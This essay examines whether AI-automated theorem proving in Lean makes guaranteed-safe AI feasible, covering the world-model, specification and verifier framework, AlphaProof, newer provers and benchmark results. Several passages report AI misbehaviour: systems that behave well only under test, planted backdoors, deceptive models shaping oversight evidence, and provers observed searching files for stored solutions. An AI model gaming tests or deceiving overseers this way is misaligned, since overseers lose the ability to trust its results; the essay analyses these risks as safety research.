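# AI-automated theorem proving as evidence on whether guaranteed-safe AI is feasible

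## Guaranteed-safe AI, machine-checked proof and degrees of alignment difficulty

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee of safety, not just a record of passed tests. The guarantee may be a proof that the system will always follow a rule, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it breaks the rule. Either kind holds within a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the family its name and a common definition. Four of its seventeen authors, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had realised at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023 how much their separate plans had in common.

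The proposals draw on formal verification, the practice of proving that a program or device behaves as specified. For decades a few specialists did this work slowly, but AI systems can now do much of it. In June 2026 the developers of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, reported that a general-purpose AI, working on its own, had converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the new code correct. Whether results like this make guaranteed-safe AI feasible depends on how much of the difficulty lay in the proofs.

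### Why tests fall short of a guarantee

Developers mostly judge a new model's safety by testing it and by having people try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this finds faults, but object that passing the tests doesn't show how many faults remain. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also use cryptography to plant a backdoor that testers would find very hard to detect without the trigger. The worst case is a system that recognises the test environment and behaves well only there, because every test assumes that the system will meet similar conditions in use, and that assumption has failed.

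They take civil engineering as their model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, discusses the example at length in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She wants the kind of claim a bridge engineer can make, which states the chance of collapse over ten years provided that nobody loads the bridge beyond a stated weight. This seems like the right form for a safety claim, but the example is less encouraging about feasibility. Bridge engineers had a workable physics of loads and materials to calculate with, and nobody has the equivalent for a general-purpose AI system deployed in an economy.

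### World model, specification, verifier

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification would require the machine to refuse sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxin. Applying it requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, which involves a good part of biology. The verifier would then have to establish, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Without the world model, the specification could refer only to the machine's inputs and outputs, which are strings of letters,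 and not to the harm they might lead to. Another example, translating a program from C to Rust, fits the same framework but is close to ordinary software verification. The specification requires the two programs to behave alike and the new one to lack certain classes of vulnerability, and the world model contains only some constraints on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

Ammann stresses in the interview that the world model is separate from the AI system and from any picture of reality a neural network may have learned in training. People use the world model to state the rule and check compliance. The AI system can remain a black box, provided that the verifier can establish what it needs to about the system or about each of its outputs.

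In the paper's formal version, a policy π assigns to every history of observations and actions a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. Returning a set lets the modeller leave some things open. For example, the model can list several ways a person might act without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must then cover all of them. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that value. A guaranteed-safe system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ in which V's result for (π, m) lies in a permissible range. Society decides what risk is permissible, ideally through some collective process.

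The proof therefore guarantees only that *π satisfies ψ relative to m*, not that the world model m is true. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the resulting risk. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps. The real system should then meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, a proof covering a thousand steps supports about 99.9% confidence, while an equally valid proof covering a million steps supports only about 37%. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues recommend deploying systems for limited periods, watching for signs that the world model has failed, and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over.

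The paper divides each component into grades, ordered by how much safety each would give if it worked. The three scales are independent and have different lengths, so entries in the same row below do not correspond.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
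| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic on top, neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated attacks through inputs and outputs |
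| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, each audited by people | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | A complete encoding of everything people might want | The same, with the most worrying regions first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known degree of coverage after finite time |
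| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes formal proof |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

According to the paper, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but nothing else has to be at its top level. Designers can mix levels within one system, using rigorous models for its sensors and looser ones for its interactions with people. The paper also lists modest early targets that would need only a limited specification: a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or an AI chip that provably stops working outside a permitted area.

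Proof search means looking for a proof of a statement already written in a formal language. It belongs almost entirely to the verifier column, at levels 9 and 10. The exception is level 4 of the world models, which requires a proof that a simplified model faithfully abstracts the underlying physics. In 2024 proof search was a serious obstacle because proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, which Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI would take over. Progress in AI theorem proving bears directly on that hope, but only indirectly on the other two components. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help with those, by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict, though a proof cannot settle whether a definition of harm is the right one.

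### A theorem in Lean

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write statements and proofs in a formal language and the computer checks them. Lean is one; Rocq and Isabelle are others. Colboubrani (2025), collecting teaching examples on the Lean community's chat forum, used about the shortest theorem one could ask for. Under a different name it is:

```
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
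```

The 
statement is the part between the first colon and `:=`, and the proof is what follows. The word `by` introduces instructions called tactics. The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation when both sides compute to the same thing. Here they do, because Lean builds the natural numbers from zero by repeatedly taking a successor, and 1 + 1 and 2 both unfold into the successor of the successor of zero.

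The tactic produces a fully explicit proof, which Lean passes to the kernel for checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. The kernel rejects an invalid proof whether the tactic that produced it is clever, buggy or the work of a neural network. If the statement had been 1 + 1 = 3, no tactic could have produced a proof that a correct kernel would accept.

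Some theorems also need axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes the three that Lean supplies for ordinary mathematics as consistent. One treats logically equivalent propositions as equal, another makes related objects equal when a mathematician groups them into classes, and the third is a version of the axiom of choice. Users may add other axioms, and a false one invalidates any proof that depends on it. Lean therefore tracks which axioms each theorem uses. The command `#print axioms one_add_one` lists them for the theorem `one_add_one`, which uses none.

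Anyone who wants to leave a gap for later can write `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean will then let even this through, with a warning:

```
theorem wrong : 1 + 1 = 3 := by sorry
```

The placeholder uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything and, according to Lean's documentation, should not appear in a finished proof. The placeholder is still useful because it lets a mathematician or an AI system lay out a long argument as a chain of unproved steps and fill them in one at a time. If any gap remains, `sorryAx` appears in the list of axioms the proof depends on.

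Theorems about software have the same structure. The main theorem for the converted zlib is that, for every string of bytes within a stated size limit and every compression setting, compressing the data and then decompressing the result returns the original. Testing could not cover all these cases. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller, so a program that wrapped its input, unchanged, in the right format would also satisfy it.

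### Hard to find, easy to check

The guaranteed-safe AI agenda depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. If there are ten possible next steps at each point in a proof, there are 10⁵⁰ candidate proofs of fifty steps, and a blind search through them could take the lifetime of the universe. Checking any one candidate means checking only fifty steps. Real proofs are messier and good provers do not search blindly, but the gap is real. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that an object in your hand is a needle.

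People therefore don't need to trust the prover, the AI system that finds the proof, or understand the proof itself. They do need to understand the checker, which the paper puts at a few hundred lines of human-written code. (That figure fits the most minimal systems; Lean's richer logic needs a larger kernel.) This is also why level 9 of the verifier scale is enough when there is a formal proof, and the human-readable proof of level 10 is optional.

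More than one program can check a Lean proof. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, built a second complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can recheck all of Mathlib, the community library of formalized mathematics, which held more than 270,000 theorems by June 2026. Others have since written checkers in the programming language Rust. If two checkers give different results for the same proof, the difference exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone. The result of a check does not depend on who wrote the proof, which makes the method attractive for use with AI systems whose motives are in doubt.

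Even so, the claim that the prover need not be trusted is easy to overstate. Kernels can have bugs, and a dishonest author could also attack other parts of the system. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, for which it recommends further precautions. A more basic limit is that a proof constrains a program only as far as the specification does. When one AI system writes both the program and the proof, it can choose whatever the specification leaves open.

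As a second safeguard, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training provers only on mathematics and computer science and letting them interact only with a proof assistant, so that they would learn too little about the outside world to be dangerous. The AI that converted zlib, however, was a general-purpose system. If general-purpose systems continue to write the proofs, this safeguard is lost, and safety will depend more on the checker and the specification.

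### How hard alignment might be

A proof about an AI system is more valuable where easier methods fail, and nobody knows where they fail. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. People who work on alignment disagree widely about how difficult it is, so it helps to treat each possible level of difficulty as a separate scenario and ask which research would be useful in it.

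*Core views on AI safety* (2023), from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three kinds of scenario by how difficult alignment is. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI model does much of the rating according to written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, and they must therefore not build one. Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, a run of well-behaved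 models is weak evidence about which kind of scenario is real.

Chris Olah of Anthropic later presented the same range informally as a spectrum of difficulty, with markers that included building a steam engine and settling the P versus NP problem. Sammy Martin turned the spectrum into a ranked list in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. He defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation.

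| Level | What would be sufficient | What the level assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special | Systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Human feedback | Careful feedback covers the edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback is too thin, and AI feedback can fill it out |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people to supervise work they could not judge unaided | Systems learn to deceive human raters, and better feedback on behaviour removes the tendency |
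| 5 | The same, with AI doing research on oversight | As level 4 |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a model's internal workings | Deception survives perfect feedback on behaviour |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems | Systems defeat oversight, but people can still contain them |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Trouble appears too fast, or only after deployment |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | No modification of deep learning is enough |
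| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Martin marks two thresholds on the list. Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a system aware of its situation may have learned to please its raters without sharing their aims. After level 7 comes what Nate Soares calls a sharp left turn, a sudden growth in strategic ability that makes earlier alignment techniques obsolete. The levels are ranked but unevenly spaced, and Martin suspects large jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. He acknowledges that the ordering is his own, and no one has measured anything on the scale. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI alignment*, groups the levels as 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10, and describes the hardest group as the one where every kind of feedback fails, whether on behaviour or on a model's internals. Read strictly, Anthropic's pessimistic scenario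 is level 10 alone, because the problems at levels 8 and 9 have solutions, even though nobody has found them yet.

### What proof would add at the hard end

Formal verification has no level of its own on Martin's list, and it was not among the research directions that Anthropic named in 2023 as the most exciting. Yet the case for it is strongest at the levels where those other directions stop working. Testing, feedback and the inspection of internals all gather evidence from a system that, by assumption, may be shaping that evidence. A deceptive system can behave well during a test, but good behavior cannot make a false statement provable. According to the follow-up article, the effort needed to verify alignment by the usual means rises exponentially with difficulty, whereas the effort needed to check a given proof does not depend on how deceptive its author was.

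Guaranteed-safe AI can also shift verification from a system's goals to its outputs. This matters at level 8 or 9, where nobody can instil the right goals in a powerful system, or be sure of having done so. A plan, design or program is released only with a proof that it meets the specification. A different version replaces the neural network in critical places with conventional code that AI has written and proven correct, which would be a step towards the new paradigm of level 9. Even if alignment were impossible and the only remedy were to stop, verified chips with location limits or remote shut-off could help governments that do not trust one another to enforce a halt.

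All of this assumes a world model that remains adequate when a very capable system is looking for its gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI dangerous enough to worry about must itself be able to plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The second point is sound, but the first shows only that a good enough model could exist, perhaps inside the dangerous system, and not that people could obtain one they can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues do offer a reason for hope. The rules of chess are far simpler than a policy for playing it well, so a readable world model may be easier to get than a readable AI. They call this an empirical question to be settled domain by domain, and chess may be an unusually easy case because people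 wrote its rules.

The objections to guaranteed-safe AI therefore differ in kind. One is that the proofs would take more expert labour than the world can supply. Others are that nobody can write the specification, that nobody can build the world model, or that the work will come too late. Automated proof search that needs little expert labour directly answers the first objection. If proofs become easy to produce, how much of the case against feasibility no longer holds?

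## How AI provers work and what they score on competitions and benchmarks

In July 2024 the leading prover was a Google DeepMind system trained at great expense solely to find formal proofs. By the autumn of 2026 general-purpose language models with access to Lean had overtaken it. This matters for feasibility because an organisation that wants proofs about its own software can rent a general model, while few could repeat DeepMind's training.

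### AlphaProof: reinforcement learning inside Lean

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which treats proving as a single-player game. A position consists of the goals still to prove and the facts available, and a move is a single tactic. Each move subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. The game ends when Lean has checked a complete proof or time runs out. AlphaProof learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), using a method derived from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Lean determines whether each attempt has succeeded, so nobody has to grade proofs by hand.

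Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof scores such a split by its longest branch instead of the total number of steps, which favours splits into parts of about equal difficulty.

AlphaProof needed a large supply of formal statements to practice on, and people had written far too few. The team therefore adapted DeepMind's language model Gemini for autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. The adapted model turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful for training, because it was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. In a safety specification, however, a mistranslation would lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

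AlphaProof's main network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib. After that, it learned from its own attempts. Given a position, the network proposes several tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and concentrates on the branches that look closest to a proof. The network then trains on each proof or disproof found, so later searches start with better proposals.

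This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. Afterwards, AlphaProof could solve around 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps each. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far longer searches.

For the hardest problems AlphaProof also trains at the time of use. A language model writes many variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof practises on them until it can prove the original or the budget runs out. Hubert and colleagues measured how much each kind of effort adds:

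| Average computation per problem | High-school competition problems (miniF2F) | Past olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

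From the top row to the bottom, the computation grows 360,000-fold and the Putnam score doubles. Scores also differ widely between subjects. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together earned 28 of 42 points at the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. This was one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five contestants had solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed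 two to three days of extra training for each of its solutions.

Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions such that ..."), another Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones, which shows that a prover is useful for rejecting false statements as well as proving true ones.

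AlphaProof's own network came close to the isolated, mathematics-only prover that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested as a safeguard.

### Specialist provers: smaller goals and repaired errors

Hubert and colleagues thought that training on AlphaProof's scale was probably beyond most academic groups. Other developers trained language models to write a whole proof at once, and several released their models for anyone to run, including the well-known DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2.

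It is easy to write a whole proof that is almost right, but Lean rejects it if a single theorem name is misremembered. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors behind failed attempts into seven kinds, including references to theorems that do not exist, confusion between integers and natural numbers, and tactics that cannot finish a piece of algebra. Many such errors are only weak evidence that the mathematical idea was unsound.

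In self-correction, the harness returns Lean's error messages to the model, which then writes a revised proof. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion parameters, can work this way. The method becomes less effective as proofs get longer. *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao et al., 2026) notes that Lean may report hundreds of errors at once, that fixing one can introduce another, and that a long history of failed versions makes it harder for the model to attend to what remains.

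Subgoal decomposition keeps the unfinished work small by proving a theorem in pieces. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 for this by reinforcement learning. A simple case looks like this:

```
theorem squares_bound (a b : ℤ) : a^2 + b^2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  have h : (a - b)^2 ≥ 0 := by sorry
  nlinarith [h]
```

The word `have` introduces an intermediate claim, here that the square of a − b is at least zero, and the tactic `nlinarith` derives the theorem from it. If `sorry` replaces the claim's proof, Lean can still confirm that the theorem follows from the claim, so the prover can work on the claim alone.

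MechMath, built by Qiu and colleagues, takes its subgoals from the parts of a proof it fails to repair. A language model first writes a solution in ordinary language and revises it until it passes three separate checks, also done by a language model. The model then translates the solution into Lean and repairs errors for several rounds. If errors remain, a program replaces the innermost faulty part with `sorry` and compiles the file again. It makes only one replacement at a time because a single mistake can cause many error messages in otherwise correct code. Once the file compiles, each `sorry` becomes a separate small theorem, with only the assumptions it needs, and goes through the whole procedure again. MechMath then inserts the finished proofs into the original one.

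Feedback of this sort makes a large difference. The Putnam competition is an annual contest of twelve problems for undergraduates in North America. Qiu and colleagues gave the 2025 problems to Goedel-Prover-V2 and two general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. None of them solved any problem in 32 separate attempts. Inside MechMath, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved eleven of the twelve. A MechMath run uses far more computation than a bare attempt, so the results are not directly comparable. Even so, a model that solves nothing without feedback may be a strong prover once it can see Lean's response.

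Scores for trained provers vary just as widely with the task. On the high-school problems of miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% within 32 attempts. Leang and colleagues reached 86.1% under the same limit with a model about 167 times smaller. On PutnamBench, a much harder set of formal versions of past Putnam problems, their larger, 32-billion-parameter model solved 93 of 672.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to use tools during reinforcement learning, did far better. It solved 86% of PutnamBench, according to *Aleph prover*, a web page by its competitor Logical Intelligence. It also solved eleven of the twelve 2025 Putnam problems. Leanstral 1.5, a more recent open model for Lean from the French company Mistral, solved 34 of the 100 advanced algebra problems in FATE-X.

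### General models in a simple loop

By 2026 many leading systems ran general models inside elaborate workflows, with separate agents to plan the proof, split the theorem into parts and prove them. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested in *h1* whether those workflows were necessary. They based their hypothesis on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Their harness, also named h1, doesn't prescribe a plan or a way to split the theorem.

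In h1, a model works on one Lean file. It can make small edits, search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code. After every edit, Lean reports the errors and open goals. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns for that round, a separate program called SafeVerify compares the result with the original statement, checks which axioms it uses and rechecks the proof with the kernel. If SafeVerify rejects the proof, a second language model call summarizes the round's confirmed progress, failed approaches and useful theorems. The model then continues from the current file and the summary. The loop ends when SafeVerify accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

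One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds, another ran for 95 hours, and a third produced a file of 7,124 lines. The instructions tell the model to ignore whether a problem is famous or unsolved, and not to give up or cheat. Moalla and colleagues included the warning against cheating because they had seen models search the computer's files for a stored solution.

To separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, they compared h1 with specialised workflows that used the same main model. The h1 figures are for single attempts:

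| Task set | Main model | Specialised workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 508 in one attempt, 597 in four | 598 |
| Putnam 2025, 12 problems | Claude Opus 4.5 | Numina, without its informal prover: 4 | 7 |
| Putnam 2025, 12 problems | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 12 | 11 |
| FormalQualBench, 23 theorems | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 | 9 |
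| Five Erdős problems, average success rate | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% | 82.5% |
| The same five and Erdős 125 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 71.7% | 68.8% |

The workflows differ a good deal. Goedel-Architect plans a network of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. Its four attempts also started from proofs in ordinary language. MerLean repeatedly breaks theorems into parts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus evolves proof sketches and can call AlphaProof. The Erdős problems in the table, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, are research questions on which DeepMind had reported results.

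Overall, the simple loop matches or slightly outperforms the workflows. Where it did worse, more attempts usually closed the gap. On Putnam 2025, h1 with Opus 4.7 solved the problem it had missed within six tries. Across 707 problems, Moalla and colleagues found only two that a specialised workflow could solve and h1 could not with a comparable model. One was Erdős 125, where all sixteen h1 attempts ended when Lean timed out. The other was a group theory theorem that MerLean split into 32 parts and proved in just over three hours. Eleven h1 attempts at it failed after a combined 255 hours, although h1 later proved it with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

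This evidence comes from h1's designers, and most of it rests on one run per problem, so a difference such as 598 against 597 is not meaningful by itself. A single run is still enough to show that a simple loop can solve a problem, since a checked proof doesn't depend on lucky grading. The results support the claim that elaborate workflows are mostly unnecessary for reaching these scores, but they give less support to the stronger claim that workflows have no use. Numina's full system, which combined three models, solved all twelve 2025 Putnam problems in well under half the total time that h1 needed with GPT-5.2.

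Even among simple harnesses, design affects the score. AxProverBase, an earlier minimal harness, has the model write a complete new proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and the same budget per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. Over 40% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped when they tried to load a part of Mathlib that did not exist. This error cannot occur in h1, which has all of Mathlib already loaded.

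Persistence also affects scores. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, solved 63 of the 100 FATE-X problems with Claude Opus 4.8. The score rose to 73 when Moalla and colleagues gave it their instructions and Lean tools, and to 83 when they ran the same model in h1. They looked at 30 problems where Claude Code had stopped on its own without a valid proof and h1 had found one. In 28 of them, SafeVerify rejected Claude Code's final file. The model could have continued but stopped too soon, and a loop that keeps it working until a proof is accepted easily corrects this.

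Progress in general models now carries over to formal proof without special training. On FormalQualBench, using the h1 harness, Opus 4.7 solved 9 theorems and its direct successor, Opus 4.8, solved 13.

### Olympiads and the saturation of PutnamBench

Qiu and colleagues note that AI systems reached gold-medal level at IMO 2025 with solutions in ordinary language, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal. Formal systems were also competitive. Leang and colleagues list ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also from 2025, among the systems with medal-level olympiad results.

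Moalla and colleagues report that three formal provers each solved all six problems of IMO 2026: AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math; Humanfia, a loop that used GPT-5.6 Sol; and h1, with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its faster configuration, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in 160 minutes. Two years earlier, AlphaProof took days to solve a single problem and could not solve the combinatorics problems.

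PutnamBench went from mostly solved to completely solved in about nine months. Logical Intelligence reported that its prover, Aleph, had solved 500 of the 660 problems by 30 November 2025, when the best earlier entry on the leaderboard had solved 462. The benchmark then grew by twelve problems, the same number as in the 2025 competition. Aleph had solved 637 of the 672 by 22 December and 668 by 6 January 2026, and the company announced on 25 August that it had solved them all. These results are the company's own announcements, but Moalla and colleagues recorded the same final total on the public leaderboard two days later.

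Moalla and colleagues report two PutnamBench scores for h1 with GPT-5.5, 670 and 672, and describe the higher number as every solvable problem. h1 solved 670 with one run per problem. The maintainers of PutnamBench later corrected several formal statements, including that of problem A5 from 2013, one of the two that h1 had missed. Moalla and colleagues then made eight new attempts at each of the two. Seven succeeded on the 2013 problem and one on the other, A6 from 2021. The total of 672 therefore depends on corrected statements and extra attempts, as do the perfect scores of other systems. The lower figure is the better measure of what h1 achieves in one attempt, while the higher one shows that the best provers can solve every correctly stated problem in the set.

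A "solved" problem is not always a proven theorem either. Logical Intelligence acknowledged that Aleph, in reaching its score of 668, gave counterexamples to 15 items. Because formal statements can contain errors, the last percentage point of a benchmark score may depend as much on the people who wrote the benchmark as on the prover.

### Harder theorems and open problems

Once several systems have solved every problem in PutnamBench, they can be compared on it only by speed and cost. Harder benchmarks still show differences in ability. FATE-X contains 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at a similar level from various fields. FC100-solved is a random sample of 100 research problems with known solutions in ordinary language, taken from Formal Conjectures, a collection of formal statements maintained by Google DeepMind.

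| Task set | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt | Other published results, up to 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FATE-X | 90 of 100 | Leanstral 1.5: 34 |
| FormalQualBench | 14 of 23 | MerLean with Claude Opus 4.7: 10 |
| FC100-solved | 78 of 100 | DeepMind's prover agent: 66; AlphaProof: 50 |

These comparisons mix models of different ages and sizes, so they measure the field's progress, not which harness is better. Scores keep rising with budget, but slowly. On FC100-solved, h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 problems, and 73 when Moalla and colleagues allowed it to spend six times as much on each. The cheap open model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 64 on the same benchmark and 43 on FATE-X. Both DeepSeek scores may be too low, because a configuration mistake switched off the summaries between rounds.

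AI provers failed more often on problems closer to current research. According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph had the best result by May 2026 on 41 theorems from recent research papers, proving 14, while the next-best systems proved 7. Aleph also solved 27 of a set of 55 Lean formalization problems. Such figures go out of date quickly. The public benchmark lean-eval collects hard problems that usually have a published solution. It checks each entry with comparator, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted copy of the statement. By 2 September 2026, AxiomProver led lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* with 264 solved problems.

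Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open. It settled eight, or about 3%. One proof shows that W(k)/2ᵏ increases without limit, where W(k) is the van der Waerden number. This is the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colours gives k evenly spaced numbers the same colour. Another proof shows that there is a quantum state of nine particles with a specific kind of maximal entanglement. Three results concern integer sequences, two concern graphs, and one is a variant of a second Erdős problem. The team first had to correct the formal statements of the two graph problems.

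The eight proofs are strong evidence that provers can do more than reproduce published arguments, but weaker evidence about research in general. A database's maintainers may list a problem as open because they don't know of a published proof. Most of the eight are also specialised questions that may have received little attention. The other 228 targets remained unsettled, and a failed search doesn't show whether a conjecture is false, too difficult, or just awkward to handle in Lean.

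### What a benchmark score is evidence of

A benchmark result shows that a prover can prove a given, well-posed statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats this, work on an existing code library, large formalization projects and claims of new research as different achievements, not successive levels of one ability. An accepted proof doesn't establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new. The paper also cautions against comparing scores across systems, because budgets, libraries and translations differ. Even an "attempt" can mean one answer from a model or days of continuous work.

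The usual worry about high scores is contamination, since a model may have seen the solutions in training. Most Putnam problems have had published solutions for years. To guard against this, Hubert and colleagues kept Putnam problems from even-numbered years, starting in 1990, out of AlphaProof's training. Leang and colleagues rewrote the miniF2F statements into close variants, and every prover they tested scored lower on them. The drop could be due to memorized solutions or to added difficulty, since some variants generalize the original problem.

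The cleanest check for memorisation is a competition held after the model's release. GPT-5.2 solved all twelve Putnam 2025 problems in h1, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six IMO 2026 problems. Moalla and colleagues chose these models because they predate the problems or their solutions. They concede that they cannot measure how much exposure to the problems in training raised scores on the older sets. Memorisation may well have raised those scores somewhat, but it cannot account for the overall advance.

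Human translation of the problems into formal statements is a more serious limit for guaranteed-safe AI. Experts wrote the formal statements for AlphaProof at IMO 2024, and Axiom Math wrote those that h1 used for IMO 2026. In each case, people had decided exactly what to prove before the prover started. The scores are therefore good evidence against the objection about expert labour, at least for statements of this kind, but they are almost no evidence about whether anyone can write the specification.

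Benchmarks also consist mainly of statements that people already know to be true, whereas nobody would know in advance whether a new AI system has a given safety property. The best provers still fail on about a tenth of FATE-X and more than a third of FormalQualBench, so a comparable failure rate would leave some safe systems without a certificate. These failures would delay deployment but wouldn't be dangerous, because a system without a proof wouldn't be deployed. It also helps that provers can disprove statements, since designers can use a counterexample to find what to fix.

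These tests also differ from safety work in scale and in the definitions they require. h1 works on a single file, and Moalla and colleagues expect larger projects to need several agents that share results and manage dependencies between files. The lean-eval benchmark gives preference to problems that can mostly be stated with existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additions. A specification for the DNA-synthesis machine would need formal definitions of pathogens and harm that Mathlib does not contain, and no competition problem tests whether an AI system can write them correctly.

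## What a machine-generated proof costs

When a general-purpose model writes the proofs, computation replaces expert labour as the main expense, and its cost determines which proofs people will ask for. A guaranteed-safe AI system might need thousands of proofs, and its developers might have to redo many of them whenever they revise the system or its world model.

### Counting the failures

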